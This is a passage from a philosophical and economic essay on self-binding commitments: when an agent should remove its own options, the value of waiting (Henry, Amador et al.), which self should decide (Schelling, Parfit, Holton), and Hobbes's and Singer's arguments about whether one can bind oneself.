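Making every permanent step harder by the same factor delays the first one but doesn't change which is likely to come first. To improve its prospects, an agent has to make ruin or bad restrictions rarer relative to sound ones. Yudkowsky's proposal that people do their own neuroscience would come close to the second row if signing a contract stayed easy. Ruin would almost disappear, and bad restrictions would become the main danger.

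Hanson is right that one moment is enough for an agent either to ruin itself or to protect itself. But the two may not be equally likely, and a mistake in one direction may do more harm than a mistake in the other. There is some reason to expect protection to come sooner, because an agent can adopt a restriction on any calm day but will ruin itself only on a bad one, and most agents have many more calm days than bad ones. This helps only an agent that uses its calm days to protect itself, though, and Phaethon refuses to sign on calm days.

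The model also assumes that a restriction holds once the agent has adopted it. One commenter objected that people in the novel can cancel a werewolf contract whenever they like. If so, signing does not end the race, because the agent could still cancel the contract in a weak moment and then ruin itself.

### When the wrong self acts first

In the model, a bad restriction is simply a mistake. Schelling raised a more troubling possibility when he asked whether the law should enforce promises that people make to themselves: "the wrong self gets the jump and legally protects its power". A person might secure the right to beat their children or keep liquor in the office, or bind themselves never to go jogging again. In Robert Louis Stevenson's story, Dr Jekyll drinks a potion that turns him into the brutal Mr Hyde. Schelling imagined Hyde using the law to make Jekyll keep the potion in stock.

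This seems less likely if, as Elster suggested to Schelling, who reports it in a footnote, typically only one of the two selves plans ahead and the other thinks only of the present episode. A drinker in the middle of a binge wants another drink and isn't making commitments about next year. If Elster is right, sound restrictions should be much more common than hostile ones.

At least one of Schelling's own cases shows that being able to plan ahead does not guarantee a good plan. He mentions girls with anorexia, whose fear of fat has grown into a phobia. The part of them that controls their eating is the part that does the damage. Schelling joked that he had forgotten whether the wrong self was the one that wanted to get fat or the one that wanted to get thin.

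A restriction can also be bad without any scheming behind it. Schelling lists proposing marriage and joining the foreign legion, both commitments, among the things people do in haste and later regret. Like Strotz, he saw that people can enlist in the army to bind themselves, but he also imagined a man who enlists in a fit of patriotism after an inspiring film, or because a woman has turned him down. He guessed that tattoos appeal to young people because they are permanent.

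He also suspected that sane, mature and stable people would be the least interested in legally binding vows. If so, the people who bind themselves would tend to be less sane, mature or stable than the general population, and bad restrictions would be more common than if a random sample of people took such vows.

Schelling gave the most weight to the objection that other people may force someone into a "voluntary" restriction. A judge in Los Angeles offered a mother on welfare, convicted of fraud, a choice between six months in jail and probation on condition that she be sterilized. Schelling pointed out that her choice was free only if the judge would have imposed the same six months had her childbearing not been an issue, and Schelling doubted this. He expected employers, parole boards and even spouses to demand permanent promises once the law made them available. A person who gives in to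 such a demand may, like Velleman's cashier, choose well and still be worse off than if they had never had the choice.

The first permanent step rules out the others, so an agent considering a sound restriction has a reason to adopt it quickly, before a bad mood or another person leads them to take a different step. But an agent in a moment of weakness has the same reason to rush into a bad one.

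## What is lost when an option is removed for good

Keeping an option and removing it for good can both turn out to be mistakes, but the agent can correct only the first, by removing the option later. So if both choices look equally good on present evidence, the agent seems to have a reason to keep the option and wait.

### What waiting is worth

A government deciding whether to build on forested land can leave the forest standing and fell it later, but it cannot put an old forest back. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, argued that this should count in favour of keeping the forest. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

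Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the road is worth 100 and the forest will turn out to be worth either 180 or nothing, with equal chances. On average the forest is worth 90, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the road. But if the planner will know the forest's value in a year, they can wait, then keep the forest if it is worth 180 and build the road if it is worth nothing, which gives an average of 140. Waiting is therefore better unless the year's delay reduces that average by more than 40.

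Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions more often than they should, even if they don't mind risk. This is an argument for waiting, but it applies only if the planners might learn something in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes this point, and adds that reversibility is a matter of degree. Someone who cancels a credit card can apply for another, so they give up much less than someone who joins the foreign legion.

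Waiting is not always best, even when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and learning. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the irreversibility effect fails for decision-makers with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning those who are very reluctant to accept less in one period for more in another.

A more important difference between self-binding and the forest is that the forest will still be there after a year's wait, whereas an agent that keeps the power to ruin itself may have used it by then. Keeping the option can therefore lead to an irreversible step too. Governments have the same difficulty with pollution. If they wait to learn how harmful a pollutant is, they may save money on equipment they don't need, but the pollutant may do permanent damage in the meantime.

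### Keep, remove or wait

Suppose an agent can override one of its own restrictions. There is a 2% chance that it will misuse the override, for a loss of 1,000, and a 10% chance that it will need the override, for a gain of 150. It can keep the override permanently, remove it now, or wait for one period and then decide. The waiting period carries a 0.2% risk of misuse, and by the end of it the agent knows whether it will need the override. If so, it keeps the override and faces the full 2% risk from then on. If not, it removes the override.

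| Choice | Expected loss from misuse | Expected gain from need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep for ever | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 10% × 150 = 15 | −5 |
| Remove now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 2 while waiting, plus 10% × 20 = 2 afterwards | 10% × 150 = 15 | 11 |

An agent that considered only removing the override or keeping it forever would rightly prefer to remove it. Waiting is better than either because it gives the agent the full benefit of the override and, in the nine out of ten cases where the agent has no use for it, ends the risk.

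Waiting can be better than immediate removal even if the wait is fairly dangerous. The chance to decide later is worth 13 before subtracting the risk of the wait, so the chance of misuse during the wait only has to be below 1.3%. If most of the danger comes early, the agent should remove the override at once. It should also do so if it won't learn anything by waiting, because it would lose 2 and then remove the override anyway.

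All of this assumes that the agent will judge soundly when it decides later. If the later self always concludes that it needs the override, an agent that waits will keep the override forever and also bear the loss from waiting, for a total of −7. Waiting is still the best choice unless the chance of having such a later self is above 61%, assuming that the later self would otherwise decide well.

That is a comfortable margin, but it depends on the later self misusing the override no more often than before. An agent is most likely to insist on keeping an override when it already wants to misuse it. If an unsound later self keeps the override and promptly misuses it, waiting loses 1,002, and a 1.1% chance of such a self is enough to make immediate removal better. An occasional error of judgement therefore matters little unless it coincides with the temptation to misuse the override.

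The later self may also fail to decide at all. An agent loses 2 for each period it puts off the decision, so after seven periods it has lost more than the 13 that the decision was worth. A naive agent may keep delaying while sincerely intending to decide next time.

Whether people should pay to bind themselves or to stay free depends partly on whether temptation or ignorance is the greater danger to them. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, used this contrast to study why people who say they value privacy give away personal data so cheaply. He offered 357 people in the United States a choice between two coffee-shop vouchers. If they took the $7 voucher, a promotional website would publish their name and favourite drink. The $5 voucher kept them off the website. They could choose at once, or a week later after an email with more details about the website. The voucher arrived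 on the same day either way.

For one group, Cofone took a dollar off both vouchers if people waited to choose, and 14.4% waited anyway. For another group, he took a dollar off if they chose at once, and 10% still chose the private voucher immediately, which he counts as paying to precommit. He concludes that uncertainty explains these decisions better than temptation. But that compares 17 people with 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Another 29% of the second group gave up a dollar to accept publication at once, which can't have been a precaution against being tempted to accept it later. Many people probably just wanted to be finished. Cofone puts more weight on the rise in the share who waited, from 22% when neither choosing at once nor waiting cost anything to 61% when choosing at once cost a dollar. But people who didn't care when they chose would also have waited for the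 extra dollar.

### Discipline with room for unforeseen needs

An agent can often remove the most dangerous uses of an option and keep the rest. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out which uses to rule out for a person who wants to save but may have a good reason to spend.

The person has a fixed sum to divide between spending c now and an amount k kept for later. How much they need to spend now depends on a number θ, which might be high because of an illness, for example. The earlier self sets the rules before θ is known. The later self knows θ and makes the choice, but nobody else can check what θ is. The two selves value the outcome as follows:

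- earlier self: θU(c) + W(k)
- later self: θU(c) + βW(k)

U and W measure how much good the money does in each period. The selves agree about the need, but the later self multiplies the value of the future by β, which is below one if there is any temptation. The earlier self can rule out any of the ways to divide the money, and wants to leave the set that will give the best results on average.

Deciding which options to remove is difficult only when the later self is both better informed and tempted. If the earlier self already knows the level of need, θ, it should leave only the division it prefers. If β is one, the later self is not tempted and will do what the earlier self would want, so the earlier self should remove nothing. Even in the difficult case, if an outsider could verify θ, the earlier self could write a contract specifying what to spend at each level of need.

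Suppose, for example, that the person has 100, U and W are both natural logarithms, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best rule is then to make the later self save at least 44.4 and leave the choice free otherwise.

| Need (θ) | Spending the earlier self would want | Later self's spending with no rule | Later self's spending under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
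| 0.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 1.25 | 55.6 | 61 | 55.6 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 65.2 | 55.6 |

The earlier self would never want to spend more than 60, even at the greatest possible need. A later self that wants to spend more must be tempted, so there is no reason to allow spending above 60. But if the later self wants to spend 50 when its need is only 0.8, the earlier self cannot distinguish this from a need of 1, at which it would approve of spending 50.

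A limit of 60 is still too high. Only a later self with a need above 1.2 would reach it, and these needs average 1.35, but spending 60 is right only for a need of 1.5. The earlier self should therefore lower the limit until it is right for the average need of the later selves who reach it. In the example this happens at 55.6, which is the right amount for a need of 1.25, the average of all needs between 1 and 1.5. This is the best rule available, although the person will overspend a little when the need is small and spend too little in a real emergency.

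Amador and colleagues proved that a simple minimum of this kind is optimal if and only if the distribution of needs meets a certain condition. Where f(θ) is the density of needs and F(θ) is the chance of a need no greater than θ, the quantity

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

must never fall as θ rises towards the point where the minimum starts to bind. In practice, this means that higher needs must not become rarer too abruptly. With β at 0.8, the density may fall by up to about 6% for each 1% increase in need.

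Suppose the earlier self also forbids spending between 40 and 50. A later self that would have spent 43 now spends 40, which the earlier self welcomes, but one that would have spent 48 now spends 50. The gap is worth making only if many more later selves would move down than up. That requires needs at the lower end of the gap to be much more common than needs at the upper end, which the condition rules out.

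Stronger temptation calls for a higher minimum. If β falls to 0.5 in the example, the minimum rises to 50 and the later self spends exactly 50 whatever its need, so it has no discretion left. The rule is also easy to carry out, because the person can put the minimum into an account that stays closed until the second period, and nobody has to judge whether the person's reasons for spending are good.

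A fine can sometimes improve on a plain limit, because a later self with a pressing need may accept a loss that a merely tempted one would not. Amador and colleagues thought they had shown that a fine never helps when there are only two levels of need, or at the highest level. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that it can help in both cases. They did not correct Amador and colleagues' theorem about when a simple minimum is optimal.

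The more serious limitation for an agent considering a permanent restriction is that the model assumes needs have an upper limit. Amador and colleagues also studied Pareto distributions, which allow needs of any size. With these, the earlier self should leave no discretion if very large needs are rare enough, but impose no restriction if they are more common, even though the later self is equally tempted in both cases. Someone who can't say how bad an emergency might get will find it hard to know which case applies.

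If checking the later self's reasons is burdensome, it may be worth doing only for large requests. Halac and Yared show in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* that when the burden of an audit is small enough, the best rule combines a limit with an escape clause. The agent may do anything up to the limit, and if the limit is a serious enough obstacle, it may ask for an audit and then do whatever the facts justify. In the savings example, someone with a need of 1.5 could then prove it and spend 60.

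### Good reasons to regret a vow

Schelling describes a man who has promised to forfeit money if anyone catches him smoking, with part of it going to the informer. He then learns that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke. In other versions, somebody develops a harmless tobacco, or new research shows that smoking is dangerous only to some people and that he is not one of them. In each case his reason for the vow is gone, but he still loses the money if someone catches him smoking.

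Emergencies are different, because the original reason for removing the option may be as good as ever. Schelling's examples are people who now need to see the children they vowed never to see again, drive after their licences were revoked, or leave the confinement they asked for. A man who gave up his licence because he drives drunk may still be a dangerous driver on the night his neighbour has to get to hospital, but keeping him off the road that night could do more harm than before.

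Schelling asked how anyone could design a way out of a commitment meant to have none. A smoker who can escape his vow by showing that tobacco won't harm him has a strong incentive to find a doctor who will say so. But some changes that would justify releasing him are easier to verify than the need in the savings model. Other people can check whether a harmless tobacco exists, though they cannot check how badly someone wants a cigarette. The smoker could also have vowed to avoid only harmful tobacco, but only if it had occurred to him that a harmless kind might exist.

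This problem gets worse with time, for the same reason that ruin becomes more likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that something will make a restriction pointless. The chance that this happens within a century is 63%, and within 500 years it is over 99%. An immortal agent that is almost certain to lapse eventually is therefore also almost certain to outlive the reason for its restriction. The restriction may still be worthwhile, since a pointless ban on smoking does much less harm than ruin. But the agent should consider the harm over the restriction's whole duration, not just the years in which it expects the restriction to be useful.

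Schelling's smoker at least knows that his vow has become a mistake, because a ban on an act leaves a person able to think that the ban is wrong. Orpheus, in Wright's novel, made his own values unchangeable. He can judge that decision only by the values he fixed, so he will be content with it even if it was a mistake, and he could not know that it was. Strotz observed that people may regret binding themselves for a time even when they were wise to do it. Orpheus's case shows that someone can also make a bad commitment and never regret it.

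Someone who suspects that a few of their moral views are wrong, but doesn't know which, has the same reason to wait as the government with the forest. Orpheus might argue that he gave up nothing, because any later change in his values would have been for the worse, judged by the values he had at the time. That argument works only if he was certain that those values needed no correction.

Fixed values do protect Orpheus in a society where one rash edit can leave a person wanting their own ruin, but they also prevent good arguments from changing his mind about what to value. Phaethon sets out to change what his society thinks is right, and Orpheus cannot come to share Phaethon's values, however good the case for them is.

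## Which self should decide

A rope that keeps a captain away from the Sirens is easy to defend, because it only stops him from doing something he already knows is foolish. Orpheus' unchangeable values are much harder to defend. Ideally, an agent that gives up an override would guard against weakness of will and still be able to learn. But a later self may want to drop the plan because it has learned something or because it is merely tempted, and it will usually offer reasons in either case.

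### What counts as weakness

Philosophers have traditionally identified weakness of will with akrasia, intentionally doing something other than what one judges best. If that is right, one can find out whether to trust a later self by asking it whether it is doing what it judges best. A man outside a bar who says "I ought to go home, but I'm going in" is weak-willed. If he says instead "I've thought again, and I ought to go in," he has changed his mind.

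Richard Holton, in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia. For Holton, weakness of will means unreasonably revising a resolution in response to the desires it was meant to defeat. Suppose someone accepts every argument for giving up meat but keeps eating it. He is akratic, but if he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, Holton would not call him weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and given in each time.

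Dropping a resolution is weak only if doing so is unreasonable. Suppose someone resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and is desperate after one. Drinking would not be weak, because carrying on would be mere stubbornness. It is also not weak to drop a resolution because one now believes, even on poor grounds, that it rested on a false premise. Holton adds that the new belief must not be a rationalisation set off by the desire the resolution was meant to resist. If Schelling's smoker reads that tobacco is harmless to people like him and lights up, whether he is weak depends on whether he would have believed the article if he had not wanted a cigarette.

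Neil Levy, writing in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, suggests that temptation can change a person's judgement about what they ought to do. The brain's dopamine system reacts to signs of an unexpected reward. If someone has decided not to smoke, an unexpected packet of cigarettes conflicts with their picture of the world, in which they are not about to smoke. The brain can remove the conflict in several ways, and sometimes the easiest is to change the picture. The person now judges that they ought to smoke, just this once, because the day has been so trying. Addictive drugs make this worse by raising dopamine directly, so the system never adapts to the reward.

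Levy's evidence comes from addiction, and he calls its extension to ordinary temptation speculative. He also thinks that weakness has several causes and doubts that introspection can reliably tell them apart. But if he is right about even some cases, a later self's sincerity is poor evidence that it has learned anything. By the traditional definition, this smoker is not weak, since he acts on his best judgement at the time. Whether he has learned anything depends on what changed that judgement. A new study of the risks is relevant to whether smoking is good for him, but a packet on the table shows only that cigarettes are available.

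### Ahab and the hot iron

Schelling opened his lectures on self-command with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken off Captain Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith approaches with a red-hot iron to cauterise the stump. Three seamen hold Ahab down while he begs them not to let the blacksmith burn him. He knows what an untreated wound will do to him, and his request is clear. They ignore it, and when the story resumes he seems to bear them no grudge.

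Schelling first thought this case was easy, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the men afterwards. He later doubted that such thanks prove much, since they come from a man who has survived and whose pain is over. If the crew told him that his other leg was infected, he might take back his thanks for fear that they would burn that one too. Asking people in advance what they would want doesn't help much either, because nobody is about to burn them. Schelling noticed a similar bias in his own work. He wrote about alarm clocks only when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed had no say.

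He concluded that he could not tell whether an hour of extreme pain is more than life is worth, any more than he could weigh one person's agony against another person's life. He still sided with the crew, but described this as siding with the Ahab who wants to live.

Schelling also imagined a patient who begs every night to die and is relieved every noon that nobody listened. The night-time self may be trapped in a gloom that will lift at dawn, or the daytime self may have a short memory and a terror of death. Schelling suggested that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake, because "both selves can be authentic". A bystander then has to deal fairly with two selves that have opposite needs. He found that people's verdicts depend on how the conflict is described. If he presents a wish to live and a wish to die, they side with the wish to live. But one can also describe some real patients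 as having a wish for death and a horror of dying, and then the frightened self resembles Ahab pleading with the blacksmith.

A bystander who can't identify the authentic self can still ask which mistake would be worse. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) discusses Jessica, who was about to swing off a cliff on a rope. She had told her boyfriend to push her if she couldn't jump. At the edge she begged him not to, and he pushed her anyway. Like Ahab, she had no complaint afterwards, and she was even glad. But Ahab could have died if the crew had listened to him, whereas Jessica would only have missed a jump.

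Sun thinks that Clayton wronged her. On Sun's account, consent protects both people's considered plans and their bodily integrity, which concerns how they experience their body at the time. So nobody can give up in advance the power to withdraw consent, even if they will be too frightened to think clearly. Sun accepts that ignoring a plea can be right on balance. For example, a family may take a suicidal relative to hospital by force if the relative once asked them to, though Sun thinks they will have some reason to feel guilty. Her argument is about what other people do to one's body, so it is not an objection to locked savings accounts.

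Elster thought that typically only one of the two selves plans ahead, and he took that one to be the authentic self. This criterion avoids any comparison of pleasures and pains. It gives the right answer for most drinkers, since the sober self pours away the whisky and the drunk self makes no plans against the sober one. But planning is a sign of foresight, which people can use for bad ends. A landlord might send an agent to evict a family because he knows he would relent if he saw the children. He is planning against his later self, and most people would side with the later self. The criterion also gives no answer about Ahab, who had made no plans either way.

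### The nobleman and the eleven-year-old

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit vast estates in several years. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will automatically give the land to the peasants unless his wife consents to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he loses his ideals, he tells her, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. (Parfit first told the story in *Later selves and moral principles*, where the young man says only "his later self".)

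Parfit notes that most people think those of sound mind can always release others from promises made to them. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Addiction, extreme pain and extraordinary temptation are exceptions because they cloud judgement, so a friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes may refuse when you beg. But the middle-aged landowner is thinking clearly, so if his wife is still bound by her promise, it must be because he is in some sense not the man she made it to.

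Parfit thinks this makes sense because he holds that what matters in personal identity is psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which vary in strength. After a great enough change, one can speak of a later self. The wife may then see her promise as made to a man who is now dead and can't release her from it. This claim is bolder than Schelling's, which was only that people act as if they had two selves.

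Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses Parfit's own principles to argue against him. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only themselves. If the landowner is so different from the young man that he cannot release the wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to give away the landowner's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And if enough of the young man survives for the promise to count, then some of his right to cancel it also survives. Beck adds that if the change in the husband amounts to a death, she is now his widow, but the document requires the consent of his wife.

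Beck's first point is hard to answer. A greater difference between the two selves weakens the landowner's claim to cancel the promise, but it also weakens the young man's claim to have made the arrangement. The young man could have avoided the problem by promising the land to the peasants. Only they could then have released him, so nobody would have had to decide whether he was still the same man.

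Mark, the eleven-year-old who foresees that he will come to like girls, is in much the same position as the nobleman. Both expect a lasting change in their values but no loss in their ability to reason. It would be silly for Mark to make a friend promise to keep him away from girls, but the nobleman's request is at least understandable. Verbeek trusts Mark's later judgement because what is good for a boy changes as he grows up. The nobleman has a reason to distrust his own later judgement, because the peasants will need the land just as much when he is forty, and owning it will give him a motive to forget their need.

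But this defence assumes that the young man's ideals are sound. Suppose a young monarchist fears he will become a socialist, and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. His arrangement has the same form as the socialist's, but many people who sympathise with the socialist would hope the monarchist's wife broke her promise.

Asking whether good arguments caused the change doesn't settle the matter either. Sun discusses the philosopher Tom Dougherty's "Subtle Sirens", whose song leaves Ulysses calm and rational but gives him a permanent desire to spend his life listening to it. Dougherty thinks the crew must untie him if he asks. One might object that the song has given Ulysses no reason to change his mind, but puberty will give Mark no reason to change his either.

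Courts have had to choose between earlier and later selves too. In *A.Z. v. B.Z.* (2000), a Massachusetts couple had signed a fertility clinic's form under which the wife would get their frozen embryos if they separated. When they divorced, the husband objected. The court found no binding agreement and said it would not have enforced even a clear one that made someone a parent against their will. Matsumura (2014), in *Binding Future Selves*, replies that the court protected the later self without explaining why. The husband's earlier choice was also about having children, so it was just as personal as his later one.

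### What entitles a past self to coerce a later one

In the comments on *Devil's Offers*, Yudkowsky asked Miller what gives a past self the right to control a future self by force, and whether the past self can really know better. Could a Christian sign a contract that entitles the Church to convert him back if he ever loses his faith? Could he instead arrange for a copy of the atheist Richard Dawkins to replace his mind and suffer eternal torture for his sins? If Miller would forbid such contracts, he must already have some idea of which states of mind are bad. This raises the question of why he doesn't outlaw those states directly.

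Miller agreed in general, but said that the werewolf contract protects people against temporary lapses in rationality. He expected to have an irrational hour some day, and thought his present self could judge better than he would then. He gave the example of the long terms that people accept when they download something. If the law enforced every clause, people would benefit from an earlier decision that stopped them from giving away too much in the fine print. He did not think the law could ban bad states directly, because there are too many combinations of mind and circumstance to judge in advance. He thought it more practical to appoint a guardian who can look at each case as it arises.

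Limiting the contracts to temporary lapses does not by itself rule out the one with the Church, because if the Church can reconvert everyone who leaves, every loss of faith will be temporary. The test has to be how long the change would last if nobody interfered. But that test would miss some of the changes Miller feared, such as a bad edit of one's own brain, which would be permanent even though the state in which a person chooses it passes quickly. His principle works better if it allows an earlier self to block choices made in a passing state of poor reasoning, however long their effects would last. A Christian who loses his faith over ten years of careful reading is not in such a state.

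Hanson raised a related puzzle in *Future Self Paternalism*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. When the economist Robert Fogel left college, his father offered him a well-paid job in the family's meat-packing business, but Fogel wanted to work for a left-wing youth organisation. His father pointed out that he could give away the extra income and pay for several activists instead of one. Fogel feared that he would give less each year until he gave nothing, so he turned the job down. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least a tenth of their income to charity. Hanson wrote that people usually justify paternalism by pointing to ignorance or irrationality, but that Fogel and Ord should expect their later selves to be just as rational and better informed.

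Ord replied that he was mainly guarding against a change in his preferences. His later self might know just as well what was right but care less about doing it. He admitted that his later self might also come to believe that keeping the money was moral, because people are biased towards moral claims that suit them. He also kept an override, since he was making a pledge rather than a fully binding contract, and would break it if, for instance, he needed a year's salary to stay alive.

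This answers Hanson if the later Ord admits that he simply cares less. But he might well think he has learned something, perhaps about how little charities achieve or how much he owes his family, and he might be right. A conclusion that saves him a tenth of his income deserves more suspicion than one that costs him money, though it could still be true.

### What one owes to one's later selves

The philosopher Paul Schofield argues that people owe duties to themselves across time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, he thinks people owe it to themselves not to ruin their later health by smoking, and not to severely limit their later choices as the Russian nobleman does. The usual objection is that a duty to oneself would not be binding, because one could cancel it at will, as a creditor can cancel a debt. Schofield answers that the demand comes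 from the person's later point of view. The young smoker can't waive it now because he does not yet have that point of view.

Critics reply that this makes the later self too much like a stranger who has not consented, since there is nothing wrong with taking a medicine that cures a severe illness today and has moderately bad side effects later. Self-binding raises a further problem because every hard binding takes away some later choice, and later points of view can conflict. Ulysses could demand to be freed while he is tied to the mast, but favor having been tied once he is safely past the Sirens. Schelling, discussing a child who begs doctors to let him die, asked how many later selves have to endorse a decision before they make a quorum.

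*How should we treat our future selves?* describes a duty that is easier to reconcile with self-binding. The duty is to avoid choices that jeopardise what a later self needs to act on any principles at all. A landowner who has given away his estates can still live by his new principles, though with less money, while a slave has much less chance of doing so.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. Mill thought others should normally respect a person's voluntary choices, partly because they are evidence that he finds the results desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who sells himself uses one free choice to give up all the later ones, so his staying with his master is no evidence that he still wants to. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free not to be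 free.

His point about evidence also applies to milder restrictions. If an agent could easily override a restriction but leaves it in place, that is some sign that it still approves, whereas obedience without an override is no evidence of approval. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill similarly argued that people judge their own interests well from experience, but not when they decide irrevocably, in advance, what will be best for them in the distant future. He did not object to every restriction, and wrote in *On Liberty* that ordinary life continually requires people to accept some limits on their freedom.

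### Four tests that can fail

These cases support four tests for whether to side with a later self: how long its state will last, what it knows, how well it can reflect, and whether the agent will approve afterwards. Each test is right in many cases but wrong in some.

A lasting change usually deserves more respect than a passing one. Panic fades in minutes, whereas Mark's interest in girls will probably last. But some people can act on a settled wish only while in a passing state. Schelling pointed out that a patient who wants to die may be able to ask for help only in a brief surge of determination, and that the self who asks may be the one that deserves recognition.

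Better information is also a reason to let the later self decide, as with Schelling's terminally ill smoker. But when the iron touches Ahab, he learns something relevant about the pain and also becomes unable to think about anything else, so the crew are still right to hold him down.

The self that can think calmly may not always be the one that should decide, although people naturally trust it and so ignore what a friend says when drunk. In Sun's counterexample, a person signs a directive refusing life-saving treatment in case they develop dementia. When they do develop it, they want the treatment, although they can no longer reason as well as when they signed. Sun thinks it would be wrong to let them die, and it is hard to disagree.

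Later approval seems to justify the crew who tied up Ulysses. But suppose a surgeon repairing a patient's broken nose also reshapes it, although the patient has refused cosmetic work. Sun argues that the surgeon has wronged the patient even if he wakes up and loves his new nose. Approval is an even weaker justification when the restriction itself produces it. Orpheus' contentment with his fixed values is one example, and another is the sincere thanks that the Church in Yudkowsky's scenario could expect from everyone it reconverted.

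## Whether an agent with full power over itself can bind itself

Which self should decide matters only if the earlier self can hold the later one to its decision. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that an agent with full power over itself could not bind itself in this way. In *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws of the state, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. He can therefore be free whenever he likes, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes then extended the argument to everyone, claiming that nobody can be bound to himself "because he that can bind, can release".

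According to Hobbes, a law of any age gets its force from whoever has the authority to keep it in force now. Even an ancient custom is law only because the sovereign's silence signals consent. A king who made a law at thirty and wants to break it at fifty is therefore not bound by his younger self, since the law remains in force only by his present will.

### Duties to oneself

The philosopher Marcus Singer made a similar argument about morality in 1959. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out its three premises:

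1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and so release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

Now suppose A and B are the same person, a smoker who has promised himself to quit. If he owes it to himself to quit, he has a right against himself. He can give up that right and release himself, but by the third premise nobody can release himself. So he never owed himself anything.

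Singer accepted this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing their determination to do it.

The most popular answer to Singer is that duties to oneself exist but nobody can waive them. Followers of Kant, for example, hold that people must respect their own humanity and cannot release themselves from this duty. Even if this answer is right, it doesn't help someone who wants to bind himself, because such duties come from facts he did not choose, and he cannot create a new one by making a vow.

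He might say instead that he owes the vow to his earlier self, who is no longer around to cancel it. Daniel Kading, an early critic of Singer, pointed out that a promise to someone who has since died can still bind, although the dead cannot release anybody. But owing vows to an earlier self would make them too hard to escape. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone promises himself to save up for a laptop, then gets a pay rise and can afford it at once. Surely he may stop saving without his earlier self's consent.

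Muñoz gives a third answer, that people who can release themselves from a duty still have it until they do. He takes this from the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reply to Hobbes. A sovereign who can repeal a law is subject to it until he repeals it, just as a student who can drop a course has to attend until she drops it.

Muñoz also translates Hobbes's claim into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, the claim becomes

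◊◊p → ◊p,

which says that whatever one may make permissible is permissible already. This is not a truth of logic. A man may ask his neighbour Carol to lend him her bicycle, and if she agrees he may ride it. It doesn't follow that he may ride it without asking.

This answers Hobbes's argument as he stated it, but it offers very little to an agent that wants to bind itself. A king who litters while littering is illegal has broken the law, but he could have repealed it first. Muñoz accepts that the law gives the king a reason only against littering while the law stands, not against littering itself.

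Muñoz says the same about duties to oneself. He holds that a fact can be a reason against an action only if it would keep its force when the agent went ahead. But someone who decides to harm himself consents to the harm, and his consent waives the duty. The duty is real, but it no longer binds him once he decides to violate it.

### Handcuffs with a key

Paul Schofield, who thinks people have duties to their later selves, compares someone who can waive a duty to herself with a prisoner who has the key to her own handcuffs. Because she can release herself, he concludes that the duty does not bind her.

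In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab agrees with Schofield that a duty must give a reason to comply, because otherwise blaming someone for breaking it would make no sense. Schaab imagines Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his brother ridiculed it, and then blames himself. If Francis waived his duty simply by deciding to destroy the painting, he has nothing to blame himself for.

Schaab's solution is that people cannot release themselves from a duty to themselves just by deciding to. The philosopher Yuliya Kanygina holds that a release counts only if the person endorses it on reflection. A medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug out of bravado has not released himself from his duty to avoid self-harm, but a leading scientist who does the same after weighing the risk against a possible breakthrough has. Schaab's own account is that people can owe things to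 themselves in a particular role. Someone who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper cannot release himself just because he wants to play video games, since that desire has nothing to do with being a philosopher.

Schaab also argues from a case that Schofield accepts, in which someone owes it to their later self to work on the paper. The duty would be no less binding if the later self could cancel it through time travel or telepathy, since other people can cancel our duties to them too. Schaab then replaces the later self with the same person's present outlook as a philosopher, and sees no important difference. But the difference does seem important, because a later self could refuse to cancel the duty, whereas a gamer who asks his own philosophical side for permission also supplies the answer. Schaab would reply that an answer the gamer made up does not count as a release.

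If Schaab and Kanygina are right, a person can cancel a vow after learning something relevant but not when merely tempted, which is what one would want from a restriction. But the person who made the vow also has to judge whether those conditions for cancelling it are met. If temptation can change what people judge best, as Neil Levy suggests, a smoker may sincerely believe that he has thought it over and released himself, and smoke while his vow is still in force.

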